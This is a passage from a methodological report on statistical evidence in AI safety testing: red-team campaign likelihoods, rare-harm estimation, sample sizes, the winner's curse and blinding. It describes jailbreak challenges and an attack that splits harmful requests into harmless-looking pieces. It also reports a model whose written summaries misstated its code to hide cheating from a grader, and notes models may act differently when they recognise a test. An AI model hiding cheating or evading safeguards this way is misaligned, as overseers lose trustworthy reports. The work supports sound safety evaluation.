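Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to attack campaigns. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). With Kaur's illustrative rates of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 0.1/0.9, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed prompt set would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide the same evidence, if the harm rates were 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for an acceptable one.

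If a second campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 85% of the time against acceptable ones, perhaps because the scoring counts trivial rule-breaking as success, one failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 1.5. Five failures in a row cut them by a factor of 7.6, which is less than a single failure of the first campaign does. Both campaigns have a 90% attack success rate against unsafe models, so that figure alone can't show which one gives better evidence.

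Both rates have to be estimated from data, and a small number of control campaigns gives imprecise estimates. If 9 of 10 control campaigns succeed, the exact 95% interval for *q*₁ runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If *q*₁ is 55% and *q*₀ is still 0.1, a failed campaign only halves the odds. *q*₀ is harder to estimate because doing so requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

Developers do build such controls. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends testing oversight systems on models trained to pursue sabotage or deception. It cites Anthropic, which trains both overt saboteurs and deceptive models to see whether its monitoring detects them. A control model that answers every harmful request is enough to check that the judge works, but the attack might still fail to expose a model that misbehaves only in unusual circumstances. According to Kaur,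 laboratories routinely build reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against those models.

### Attacks that nobody tried

A positive control doesn't extend the bound to attacks unlike those in the test. Suppose that 520 prompts with no failures give a bound of 0.57% for the kinds of request tested, and that 2% of real requests are of other kinds. All of that 2% could get harmful answers, so the bound for all requests is 0.98 × 0.57% + 2%, or about 2.6%. Testing more prompts of the same kinds can't bring it below 2%, and attackers who find a kind of request that works can use it every time.

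Small changes in wording can greatly raise the probability of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful questions, without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at about one in a million, but at 19% for the worst of the 25 paraphrases.

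Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a challenge for skilled attackers. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by a safety filter. None of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, despite a prize of up to $15,000.

If each participant counts as one independent campaign, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that a similar person would succeed with similar effort. That is useful evidence, but at 1.6%, a thousand such attackers would still produce about 16 successes. Participants spent only around 16 hours each on average, so the bound doesn't cover a team that works for months. Since success required answers to all ten questions, the result doesn't show how often people got answers to some of them.

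Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that further testing found the classifiers still vulnerable to two broad categories of attack, one of which splits harmful information into pieces that each look harmless. The earlier clean result was accurate for the attacks people had tried by then. Anthropic describes the successor system as having "no universal jailbreak yet discovered", and a reader should ask the same questions about that result: how many independent campaigns tested the system, how much effort they involved, and how quickly the same people could break the model without the filter.

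### Other evidence about rare harms

Rare harms matter because AI models are used at large scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a harm with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times daily. By the rule of three, bounding a rate at one in a million takes three million trials with no failures.

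Kaur's sample sizes are for testers who learn only whether each answer was harmful. Developers can learn more by sampling one prompt many times and looking inside the model. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small models. When each model gave its single most predictable answer, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. Over 10,000 random samples per question, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo 3, which had the fewest such questions, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

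Judge errors could explain part of this. If an automated judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of the questions a model always answers safely would still show at least one "harmful" answer after 10,000 samples each. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests that the judge did better than that, at least on Olmo's refusals, but someone would need to read the flagged answers before trusting the percentages.

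Drawing 10,000 answers per question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a "harmful" direction to its internal activations, sampled answers from the copy, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original was to write it. If the copy writes an answer 1% of the time and the original writes it one time in a million, that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

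The method depends on the copy failing in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the copy rarely produces some of the original's failures, the weights can become enormous and the estimate can collapse. A very low estimate may therefore mean that the copy missed the dangerous answers. This doubt applies to the one-in-a-million figure for Phi-4, because the 10,000 direct samples used to check it are far too few to confirm it.

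Liu and colleagues avoid the unsafe copy. Their method, *weighted ensemble* sampling, starts many answers from the original model and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they look to end in harm. It copies answers that look more likely to, drops some of the rest, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. For example, if 5 of 100 unfinished answers look most likely to end in harm, the method might turn them into 50 copies that share a weight of 5%. If two of the copies end in harm, the estimate is 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped. A single run can still miss the harm and return zero, especially if the grouping is poor.

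Both methods estimate the risk for prompts that the developer already has. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to extend such estimates to many more prompts. They measured each prompt's probability of producing the harm, including prompts that almost always got a refusal, and took the ten highest. Among the highest probabilities, the share of prompts above a given probability falls roughly along a straight line on a suitable logarithmic scale, so they fitted a line to those ten points and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across their tests of the single worst prompt, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

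This makes good use of near misses, which a simple count of failures ignores. But most of the experiments tracked the probability of one harmful text or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful instructions. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. For similar forecasts, Angell and colleagues split their paraphrases at random into a test group and a "deployment" group, so nearly every question in the second group also had paraphrases in the first. The forecasts' success is therefore evidence only about new wordings of questions already tested.

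When a harm is too rare to measure with any feasible set of prompts, Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence, such as studies of a model's internal workings, trials of whether access to the model helps people do dangerous things, and structured expert judgement. Researchers would need to work out separately how much weight a reassuring result from each kind of evidence deserves, which Kaur leaves to future work.

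## Choosing a sample size and discounting lucky results

The developer in the running example picked 40 prompts without a calculation. To plan a test, it would choose the smallest improvement it wouldn't want to miss, then work out how many prompts are needed to detect that improvement. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive and aim for 80% power, which means missing a real effect of the chosen size one time in five.

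With separate prompts for each arm, true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and an average rate *p̄*, each arm needs

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 term sets how large an observed difference has to be to count as significant. The 0.84 term sets the true difference far enough above that threshold that 80% of tests will give a significant result.

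| True fall in attack success rate | Independent prompts per arm | Harmful answers expected in both arms together |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 10% | 62 | 25 |
| 30% to 20% | 294 | 147 |
| 20% to 10% | 199 | 60 |
| 10% to 5% | 435 | 65 |
| 1% to 0.5% | about 4,670 | 70 |

In the last three rows, detecting a halving in the rate of harmful answers takes roughly 60 to 70 harmful answers, although the number of prompts varies more than twentyfold. Rare harms need large tests because collecting that many harmful answers takes so many prompts.

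These are minimum numbers. The more conservative Fisher's exact test would require about 72 prompts per arm for the first row. If the prompts came in groups of five from shared templates, with the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the 62 would rise to about 136.

The same formula can also be used to calculate the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would detect with the chosen power. For a starting rate of 30%, this effect is about 24 percentage points with 40 prompts per arm, 16 points with 100 and 9 points with 400. The developer's test could therefore reliably detect only a fall to about 6% or lower.

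For a claim about the training recipe, the developer has to count training runs instead. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points and each run answers many prompts, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 4 runs per arm, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 11.

### Pairing and repeated answers

Sending the same prompts to both models usually reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty between prompts partly cancel out. In the running example, the reduction depends on how many prompts improved and how many worsened as the count fell from 12 to 4. If eight improved and none worsened, about 32 shared prompts would give 80% power to detect a fall with that pattern. If twelve improved and four worsened, it would take about 71, so the paired analysis would not reduce the number needed.

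Kotawala (2026) found in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that, across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, unpaired sample-size calculations gave a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as paired ones. Kotawala also warns against calculating the paired sample size by multiplying a one-arm sample size by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. When the models have similar rates, the variance of the difference between their scores is about 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of one model's scores, so leaving out the 2 halves the sample size. For rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the mistake gives 515 prompts instead of 1,028.

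*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a safety layer for chatbots and set a minimum of 197 conversations per model to detect an effect about as large as the gap between 50% and 60%. That minimum matches the one-arm formula, so it is right for a paired comparison only if the scores with and without the safety layer have a correlation of about 0.5. With a correlation of 0.2, the study would need about 314 conversations per model.

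*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates that 185 items are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in how often a judge changes its verdict, and 477 are enough for a rise from 5% to 8%. It reports that only one of its models had enough items to detect the smaller rise. The calculation treats the 5% as a known constant, but the study had to measure it too. If the two measurements were uncorrelated, detecting the rise to 10% would take about 430 items rather than 185.

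Asking for several answers to each prompt can reduce the number of prompts further. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave testers of language models a formula that covers both pairing and repetition. With *K* answers per prompt from each model, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/*K*] / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² measures how much the gap between the models' true rates varies from prompt to prompt. The two σ² terms measure the average randomness of each model's answers. Repeating prompts reduces only the σ² terms.

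Miller's sample-size formula is sound, but the worked examples use the wrong value for the variance ω². The main example uses 1/9, which gives 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. The stated assumptions (rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with a correlation of 0.5 between models) give 1/12, and so about 727 questions. In a second example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the corrected variance, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8, so repetition helps slightly more than Miller's figures suggest.

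Suppose the developer's attack prompts vary widely in how often they work, as in the middle row of the earlier table on numbers of tries, and their success rates against the two models have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting the fall from 30% to 10% would then take about 50 prompts if each model answers each prompt once, or about 15 if each model answers each prompt ten times. The second design uses 300 answers instead of 100, so it makes sense when good attack prompts are scarcer than computing time. If every prompt either always works or never does, the extra answers add no information.

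### The power of eight safety test suites

Kaur also calculated how well the eight test suites mentioned earlier could detect a halving of the harm rate. None had 80% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

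If the harm rate is 8% and the intervention halves it, four of the eight suites have adequate power. The results depend heavily on these assumed rates, which Kaur applied to every suite and describes as defensible rather than authoritative.

The percentages are also for a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. With the usual two-sided test, AdvBench's power would be about 15% and SafetyBench's about 47%. But the calculation treats the two models' results as independent, and a developer would normally test both models on the same prompts. In the best case, where every prompt that breaks the new model also broke the old one, sharing prompts cuts the number needed from 4,670 to about 1,560, which is still three times the size of AdvBench.

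A test this weak will usually miss a real improvement, and when it does find one, it will exaggerate it. Suppose an intervention halves a 1% harm rate, and the developer sends AdvBench's 520 prompts to the model with and without it. The expected counts are about five harmful answers without the intervention and three with it. On Fisher's test, counts of 5 and 0 are not significant, but 6 and 0, 8 and 1, or 10 and 2 are. If the developer finds a significant reduction, it would therefore be 80% to 100%, when the true reduction is 50%.

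### Why significant results from weak tests overstate the effect

This exaggeration is often called the *winner's curse*, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating what the prize is worth. It happens even when the test is unbiased. Suppose 1,000 developers each run the 40-prompt test on safety training that truly lowers the attack success rate from 30% to 20%. Their estimates of the reduction average 10 points, the true value, with a standard deviation of nearly 10. An estimate typically has to reach about 19 points to be significant, and about 180 of them do. Those 180 estimates average 24 points.

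The *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The table gives approximate values for tests with 40 separate prompts per arm and a starting rate of 30%.

| True fall | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% | 24 points | 4.8 |
| 10 points | 18% | 24 points | 2.4 |
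| 15 points | 36% | 25 points | 1.6 |
| 20 points | 61% | 25 points | 1.3 |

The third column shows that significant estimates from a test of this size average about 24 or 25 points whether the true fall is 5 points or 20, so the size of the estimate is little help in judging the size of the effect. With 400 prompts per arm and a true fall of 10 points, the power would be 91% and the average significant estimate 10.6 points.

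*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020) works through a similar case from psychology. With 33 people per group and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the power is 13%, every significant estimate is larger than 0.49, and the exaggeration ratio is 3.11. When a small, noisy study gives a significant result, noise probably helped it reach significance. The paper also describes the fallacy of a researcher who sees such a result and concludes that the effect must be especially strong to have shown up at all.

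When a study has very low power, a significant result can even point in the wrong direction. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power, in which significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

### Planning the follow-up

An inflated estimate also makes the next study too small. Suppose the developer assumes that the 20-point fall it measured is accurate and plans a second test with 62 new prompts per arm. If the true fall is 10 points, the test would need 294 prompts per arm for 80% power. With 62, it has only about a 25% chance of finding a significant improvement, so about three times out of four the developer would conclude that a useful intervention had failed to replicate.

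A significant result can fail to replicate even when its estimate is accurate. If a result has a p-value of exactly 0.05 and the true effect equals the observed one, another test of the same size has a 50% chance of being significant. Raising that chance to 80% would take about twice as many prompts.

That 50% is an example of *observed power*, which researchers calculate after a study by treating the observed effect as the true one. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains that observed power contains the same information as the p-value. On a standard two-sided test, a p-value of 0.01 always gives an observed power of about 73%, and a p-value of 0.20 gives about 25%. A study with a non-significant result will therefore nearly always seem to have "lacked power", whether it used 40 prompts or 40,000. When a result is significant, observed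 power is usually too high because the estimated effect tends to be too large.

Power calculated after a study can still be useful if the assumed effect comes from something other than the study's data, such as earlier research or the smallest improvement worth having. Altoè and colleagues recommend this approach. Kaur's proposed reporting template has a field called "observed power", but it avoids the problem because it uses an effect the tester specified in advance. In the last table, a reader who thinks safety training of this kind usually achieves about 10 points can see that the developer's test had 18% power and that a significant estimate would be more than double the true effect.

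### How large the overstatement is in medicine

In medicine, researchers have enough trials to estimate the typical overstatement. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) collected one main result from each of 23,747 randomised trials in Cochrane's database. Nobody knows the true effect in any single trial, but its standard error indicates how much random noise to expect. The researchers removed that noise from the spread of results to estimate how large the true effects were relative to the standard errors.

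The median trial had only 13% power to detect its true effect, and about 88% of trials had less than 80% power. Researchers usually choose a sample size that would detect a benefit worth having, and many treatments turn out to have a smaller benefit or none, so low power doesn't mean that the researchers planned badly.

If a trial with the median power reaches significance, its expected exaggeration ratio is 2.9. But a reader knows only a trial's result, not its power. Van Zwet and colleagues estimate that a result just significant at the 5% level typically overstates the effect by a factor of 1.7. This is lower than 2.9 because trials with higher power produce a disproportionate share of significant results.

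The developer's result is also just significant. For yes-or-no outcomes, the factor applies to the logarithm of the odds ratio, and dividing that logarithm by 1.7 changes the odds ratio from 0.26 to about 0.45. Starting from 30%, the new model's rate would then be about 16% instead of 10%, a fall of 14 points rather than 20. This correction is rough, and formal methods of shrinking an estimate are more rigorous. The correction also assumes that safety interventions resemble medical treatments in how often they work and how well researchers test them.

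Another way to look for overstatement is to compare small trials with large ones of the same treatment. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes*, did this for 221 randomised trials in 25 meta-analyses (analyses that pool several trials). They divided the small trials' pooled odds ratio by the large trials', where an odds ratio below 1 means benefit. This *ratio of odds ratios* averaged 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 0.95. If a drug had no effect in large trials, small trials would typically show a 15% reduction in the odds of a bad outcome.

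The ratio was 0.81 for small trials published in or before the year of the first large one. For example, small trials of the gout drug colchicine gave an odds ratio for death of 0.78, while large ones gave 1.01.

The winner's curse can't be the whole explanation, since only 15 of the 175 small trials had a statistically significant result. Small trials also had a higher risk of bias from missing data and from how researchers measured outcomes. The ratio also varied by type of drug. It was 0.93 for anti-infective drugs and 0.97 for drugs acting on inflammation and immunity, and neither differed significantly from 1.

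Other comparisons show a similar pattern. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions* (de Vries, Schoevers and colleagues, 2023) found that psychiatric trials with adequate power had effects about 20% smaller than the rest. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* compared 82 trials of at least 10,000 participants with smaller trials. The results agreed overall, but smaller trials published before the corresponding very large trial gave more favourable results.

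One study seems to contradict all this. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) compared the effects in studies cited more than 2,000 times with those in later or larger research. The average inflation ratio was 1.03 (interval 0.88 to 1.21), so they found no systematic overstatement. Other calculation methods gave ratios up to 1.14, still not significantly different from 1.

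The contradiction is weaker than it looks. Only 24 of the 89 studies had a suitable replication, and 22 of those had appeared in one leading journal. Among the 13 studies whose significant result was significant again in the replication, the median original p-value was also far from borderline, at 0.00003. Estimates that far past the threshold didn't need much luck to reach it, so the theory predicts little inflation. A p-value of 0.04 from a small study therefore warrants a much larger discount than a p-value of 0.00003.

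### Whether the discount applies to safety tests

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of the winner's curse in AI testing, although it studies leaderboards rather than safety interventions. Across 14 benchmarks, it estimates that luck added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software tasks, correcting for luck lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction.

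The same thing happens when a developer selects among its own models. Suppose it trains ten versions, each of which truly gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and keeps the one that does best on 40 prompts. If the versions' results are independent, the winner will give about four harmful answers on average, the same number as the new model in the running example. The developer can avoid this bias by choosing the version on one set of prompts and measuring it on another. Xu and colleagues did this with halves of each benchmark and found that the winning score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction.

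Safety interventions may need a smaller discount than medical treatments because many have larger effects. Højmark and colleagues found a gap of 78 percentage points between two versions of o3, which is much too large for the winner's curse to matter. A filter that blocks nearly every attack in a test is also far from a borderline result, at least for those attacks. Testing another prompt costs less than enrolling another patient, so a developer can often remove most of the winner's curse by running a few hundred more prompts.

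AI developers can try more configurations than medical researchers and report the best, and their standard errors often ignore differences between training runs. Both make the overstatement worse than the medical figures suggest. For rare harms, the power in Kaur's calculations is about as low as in van Zwet and colleagues' trials, so the factor of 1.7 is a reasonable starting point for a just-significant safety result. Nobody has measured whether it is right.

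Researchers could estimate the typical power of safety tests, and how much to discount a borderline result, from a few thousand safety experiments. For each experiment, they would need an effect estimate and a standard error based on the right unit, whether that is prompts, attack campaigns or training runs. They could also use these data to check whether reported effects are larger in small tests than in large tests of the same intervention. No collection of safety experiments comparable to Cochrane's collection of clinical trials seems to exist.

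The collection would have to include all unpublished experiments, or at least a sample of them. If developers publish mainly their successes, a histogram of the published results would show a shortage just below the significance threshold, and calculations like van Zwet and colleagues' would overestimate the true effects. Follow-up tests would also have to repeat the original attacks as well as try new ones. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether an intervention's benefit shrank because the first estimate was lucky or because attackers had learned to get around it.

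## Blinding the raters, the attackers and the model

The calculations so far assume that the rater's marks are correct. A rater who hopes the intervention works could distort those marks, by an amount that depends partly on how many answers are borderline.

Suppose the old and new models are equally harmful. Each gives 40 answers, of which 5 are plainly harmful, 25 are plainly harmless and 10 are borderline, meaning a fair rater could mark them either way. A rater who expects the new model to be safer marks 7 of the old model's borderline answers as harmful, but only 3 of the new model's. The attack success rate then seems to fall from 30% (12 of 40) to 20% (8 of 40).

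This bias equals the share of borderline answers multiplied by the gap between the rater's two standards, here 25% × (70% − 30%) = 10 points, so adding prompts doesn't reduce it. With 400 prompts per arm, the false ten-point fall would have a p-value of about 0.001.

In the running example, a rater with these standards would account for half of the 20-point fall if each arm had 10 borderline answers. The old model's 12 harmful answers could be 5 plain cases and 7 borderline ones, and the new model's 4 could be 1 plain case and 3 borderline ones. A rater who marked half of the borderline answers as harmful in both arms would have counted 10 and 6, a difference with a p-value of about 0.4. If the developer reported the number of borderline answers, readers could at least work out the highest and lowest possible results, which here are a 15-point rise and a 35-point fall.

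### What medical trials show about unblinded assessors

Medical researchers have tried to measure how much unblinded assessors distort results. They usually report a ratio of odds ratios, as in the comparison of small and large trials. Here, a value below 1 means the treatment looks better when assessors know who received it.

The estimates in the table come from two reviews, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) and *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023). The last column shows how much of the developer's 20-point fall would remain after correcting for a bias of the estimated size.

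| Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval | Corrected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective outcomes, one study (Page and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 | 15 points |
| Blinded and unblinded assessment within the same trials, three studies (Pitre and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 19 points |
| Trials with and without blinded assessors, 12 studies (Pitre and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 | 18 points |
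| The same after adjustment for other differences, one study (Pitre and colleagues) | 1.04 | 0.88 to 1.22 | 20 points |

Most of these estimates suggest a modest bias. Page and colleagues concluded that design flaws distort subjective outcomes most, although their estimate for assessors comes from a single study and has a wide interval. Pitre and colleagues' results were similar when they looked only at subjective outcomes, so their review doesn't confirm that these are distorted more. They also rated nearly all the studies they reviewed as having a high or probably high risk of bias.

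The 2020 MetaBLIND study found no average difference between trials with and without blinding. Pitre and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2022, so their review probably includes MetaBLIND and isn't independent evidence.

Comparisons within trials and between trials can disagree about the effect of blinding because only within-trial comparisons hold the trial's other features fixed. In a within-trial comparison, two assessors judge the same outcome in the same patients, but only one knows which treatment each patient received. A consistent gap between their verdicts most likely comes from that knowledge. A between-trial comparison sets trials that used blinding against trials of similar treatments that didn't. Researchers who blind their assessors may also randomise more carefully, so part of the apparent effect of blinding may come from better randomisation.

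Poor reporting can have the opposite effect. In *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (2015), Kahan, Rehal and Cro examined 125 trials in which at least some of the people involved knew the treatments and someone had to assess the outcome. Only 26% reported blinded assessment, and 51% gave no information about it. If a reviewer classes a blinded trial as unblinded because its blinding wasn't reported, the blinded and unblinded groups become more alike and the measured difference between them shrinks. Biases in opposite directions can also average out to near zero, since some assessors favour the new treatment and others distrust it.

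The within-trial evidence covers only 83 trials in Pitre and colleagues' review, and researchers may be more likely to assess an outcome twice when they already suspect bias. It is still the better guide to how a hopeful rater might skew the developer's counts, because it compares verdicts on the same material.

Unblinded trials may also understate side effects. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that odds ratios for harm were 32% lower in trials where participants knew their treatment, and also 32% lower where care providers knew it, but each analysis used only about 80 trials. Whether outcome assessors knew the treatment made no difference, with a ratio of 1.00 (interval 0.94 to 1.07) across 858 trials.

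In a safety test, wrongful refusals are a side effect of the intervention, so a tester who hopes it works might undercount them. The medical result gives little direct support for this, because the assessors are the closest counterpart to the developer's rater. The bias was also about as large for objective outcomes as for subjective ones, which suggests that lenient judgement wasn't the main cause.

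Harmfulness is usually closer to a subjective outcome than an objective one. Pitre and colleagues call an outcome objective if it leaves no room for interpretation, such as death or an established laboratory measurement. Whether half a set of instructions counts as harmful is open to interpretation, and the automated judges that Wan and colleagues compared disagreed widely about the same answers. Some safety outcomes are objective, such as whether an agent sent a password to an outside address. Blinding matters less for these, although someone still has to decide which runs to exclude.

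### How a description changes people's ratings

An experiment with language models gives more direct evidence that expectations affect ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models from the GPT and Claude families to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, each person saw a web page, chosen at random, that described either the model they were about to use or a stronger or weaker one from the same family.

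People who had read a description of a stronger model rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale before using it, against 4.79 for people who had read a description of a weaker one, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Working with the model narrowed the gap but didn't close it. GPT-5 scored the finished work against a rubric, and the scores depended on the real model and showed no effect of the description. People's impressions changed with whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, but not with the quality of their work.

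The finding on quality is less certain than the finding on impressions. With 54 people per type of description, a comparison of two groups has 80% power only for differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The participants also gave overall impressions, whereas a safety rater marks single answers against a rubric, so expectations should affect the marks less. The developer therefore can't use the experiment to work out how many of the 12 and 4 harmful answers are due to the labels.

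The developer could find out with a similar design. Two raters would mark the same answers, and a coin toss would decide which rater sees an answer labelled "old model" and which sees it labelled "new model". Both raters read the same text, so a consistent difference in marks between the two labels would have to be bias. If a quarter of the answers are borderline and the raters lean as in the first example, about 110 answers would give an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point bias.

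### A procedure for raters

Preventing the bias is usually simpler than measuring it. In Kahan and colleagues' review, 71% of the open trials with independent assessors reported blinding them, compared with 24% of those in which a doctor or carer assessed the outcome. The reviewers suggest sending photos or recordings to an outside committee. Safety testers can store every answer as text, which serves the same purpose as a recording.

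For the developer's 80 answers, the procedure could be:

1. Write the rubric before anyone reads the answers, with a rule for each kind of borderline case that is likely to come up. One rule might be that a refusal followed by instructions counts as harmful if the instructions would save an attacker work.
2. Remove model names, dates, file names and anything else that identifies the arm, and give each answer a random code. Someone who does no rating keeps the key.
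3. Mix the two arms and shuffle them. A rater who marks all the old model's answers on Monday and all the new model's on Tuesday may have become stricter, or more tired, in between.
4. Add some harmful and harmless answers on which experts already agree. They show how often the rater makes mistakes and whether the rater's standard drifts.
5. Decide which answers to exclude, such as replies that a bug cut short, before opening the key. Morabito and colleagues screened their participants in this way and replaced ten of them without knowing which description each had seen.
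6. After all the marking is finished, ask the rater to guess which model gave each answer.

If a second rater marks the same answers independently, their disagreements also give a rough count of the borderline cases.

A working intervention makes raters' guesses about which model wrote each answer more accurate, even if the blinding is perfect. In the running example, a rater who attributes every harmful answer to the old model and every harmless one to the new model would get 48 of the 80 right (12 + 36) without recognising either model's style. A rater who guesses at random will usually get between 31 and 49 right.

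A better check compares the rater's guesses on answers with the same mark. The old model gave 28 harmless answers and the new one 36. If the rater guesses "new model" for most of the new model's harmless answers but for few of the old model's, something in the text reveals which model wrote it.

Raters are most likely to recognize the new model by the way it refuses. Safety training can leave a model with a stock phrase, such as an offer to discuss the history of the topic instead, and after a few dozen answers a rater will connect the phrase with the more cautious model. Kahan and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where patients and doctors may guess the treatment from its side effects.

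Recognising the new model from a complete refusal doesn't bias the mark, because any rater would mark the refusal harmless. But when the stock phrase precedes usable instructions, a rater who recognises the new model may mark the answer too leniently. The developer could delete the phrase, but a warning or partial refusal may affect how harmful the answer really is. It could add answers from other models with the same phrase, so that the phrase no longer identifies the arm. Or it could give raters a list of the steps in a dangerous procedure, ask only which ones each answer supplies, and calculate the mark from their responses. The rater's expectations probably affect the last option least, but someone has to write a list for every request.

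A model's account of its work can also mislead a rater. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs in which an automated grader had flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The flags at first looked like grader errors because of how the model described its solutions, but a closer look showed that the numbers in those descriptions differed from the ones in its code. Raters need to see an agent's actions as well as its summary. Automated judges need the same precautions, and they also make errors that blinding doesn't fix.

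### Attackers who know the target

Red-teamers can bias a comparison before any rater sees an answer. A red-teamer who knows which model has the new safety training might try harder to break it, because success would be more impressive, or give up sooner, because the attempt seems hopeless.

Suppose every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success against either model. A tester who makes 20 attempts on the old model and 10 on the new one has a 64% chance of breaking the old model at least once and a 40% chance of breaking the new one. The safety training then appears to lower the chance of a break by 24 points even though it did nothing, and a perfectly blinded rater would not notice. If the tester made the extra attempts on the new model instead, the same training would appear to make the model worse, and training that works could appear to have no effect.

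Nobody seems to have measured how much red-teamers' effort changes when they know which model is defended. The closest evidence again comes from Morabito and colleagues, whose descriptions of the model also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, people who expected a stronger model than they got sent more and shorter messages, with less time between them. People who expected a weaker one sent fewer, longer messages and collaborated more. But these people wanted the model to help them, while red-teamers want it to fail, and the pattern was weaker on the other two tasks.

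The nearest counterparts in medicine are doctors who know which treatment their patients are getting and may care for them differently. Pitre and colleagues found a ratio of 0.92 for trials that didn't blind care providers, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.07, so the bias could be modest or absent.

The developer can hide which model testers are attacking by giving them the same interface for both models, with neutral names and a random order. The order matters because a tester who attacks the old model first may carry a successful trick over to the new one. This may not work for long, since testers will soon notice a distinctive refusal, a filter's fixed error message or a delay while the filter runs.

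The test therefore also needs safeguards that work even when testers have guessed which model they are attacking. Testers should have the same time, maximum number of attempts and reward for breaking either model. A log of attempts lets readers compare the effort spent on each. If testers still stop early on one model, the developer can compare how often each model broke within a number of attempts that every tester completed.

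### Models that recognise a test

The control group in a drug trial often takes a placebo so that patients can't tell which treatment they are getting. A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Blinding the rater doesn't help with this, because the behaviour itself has changed.

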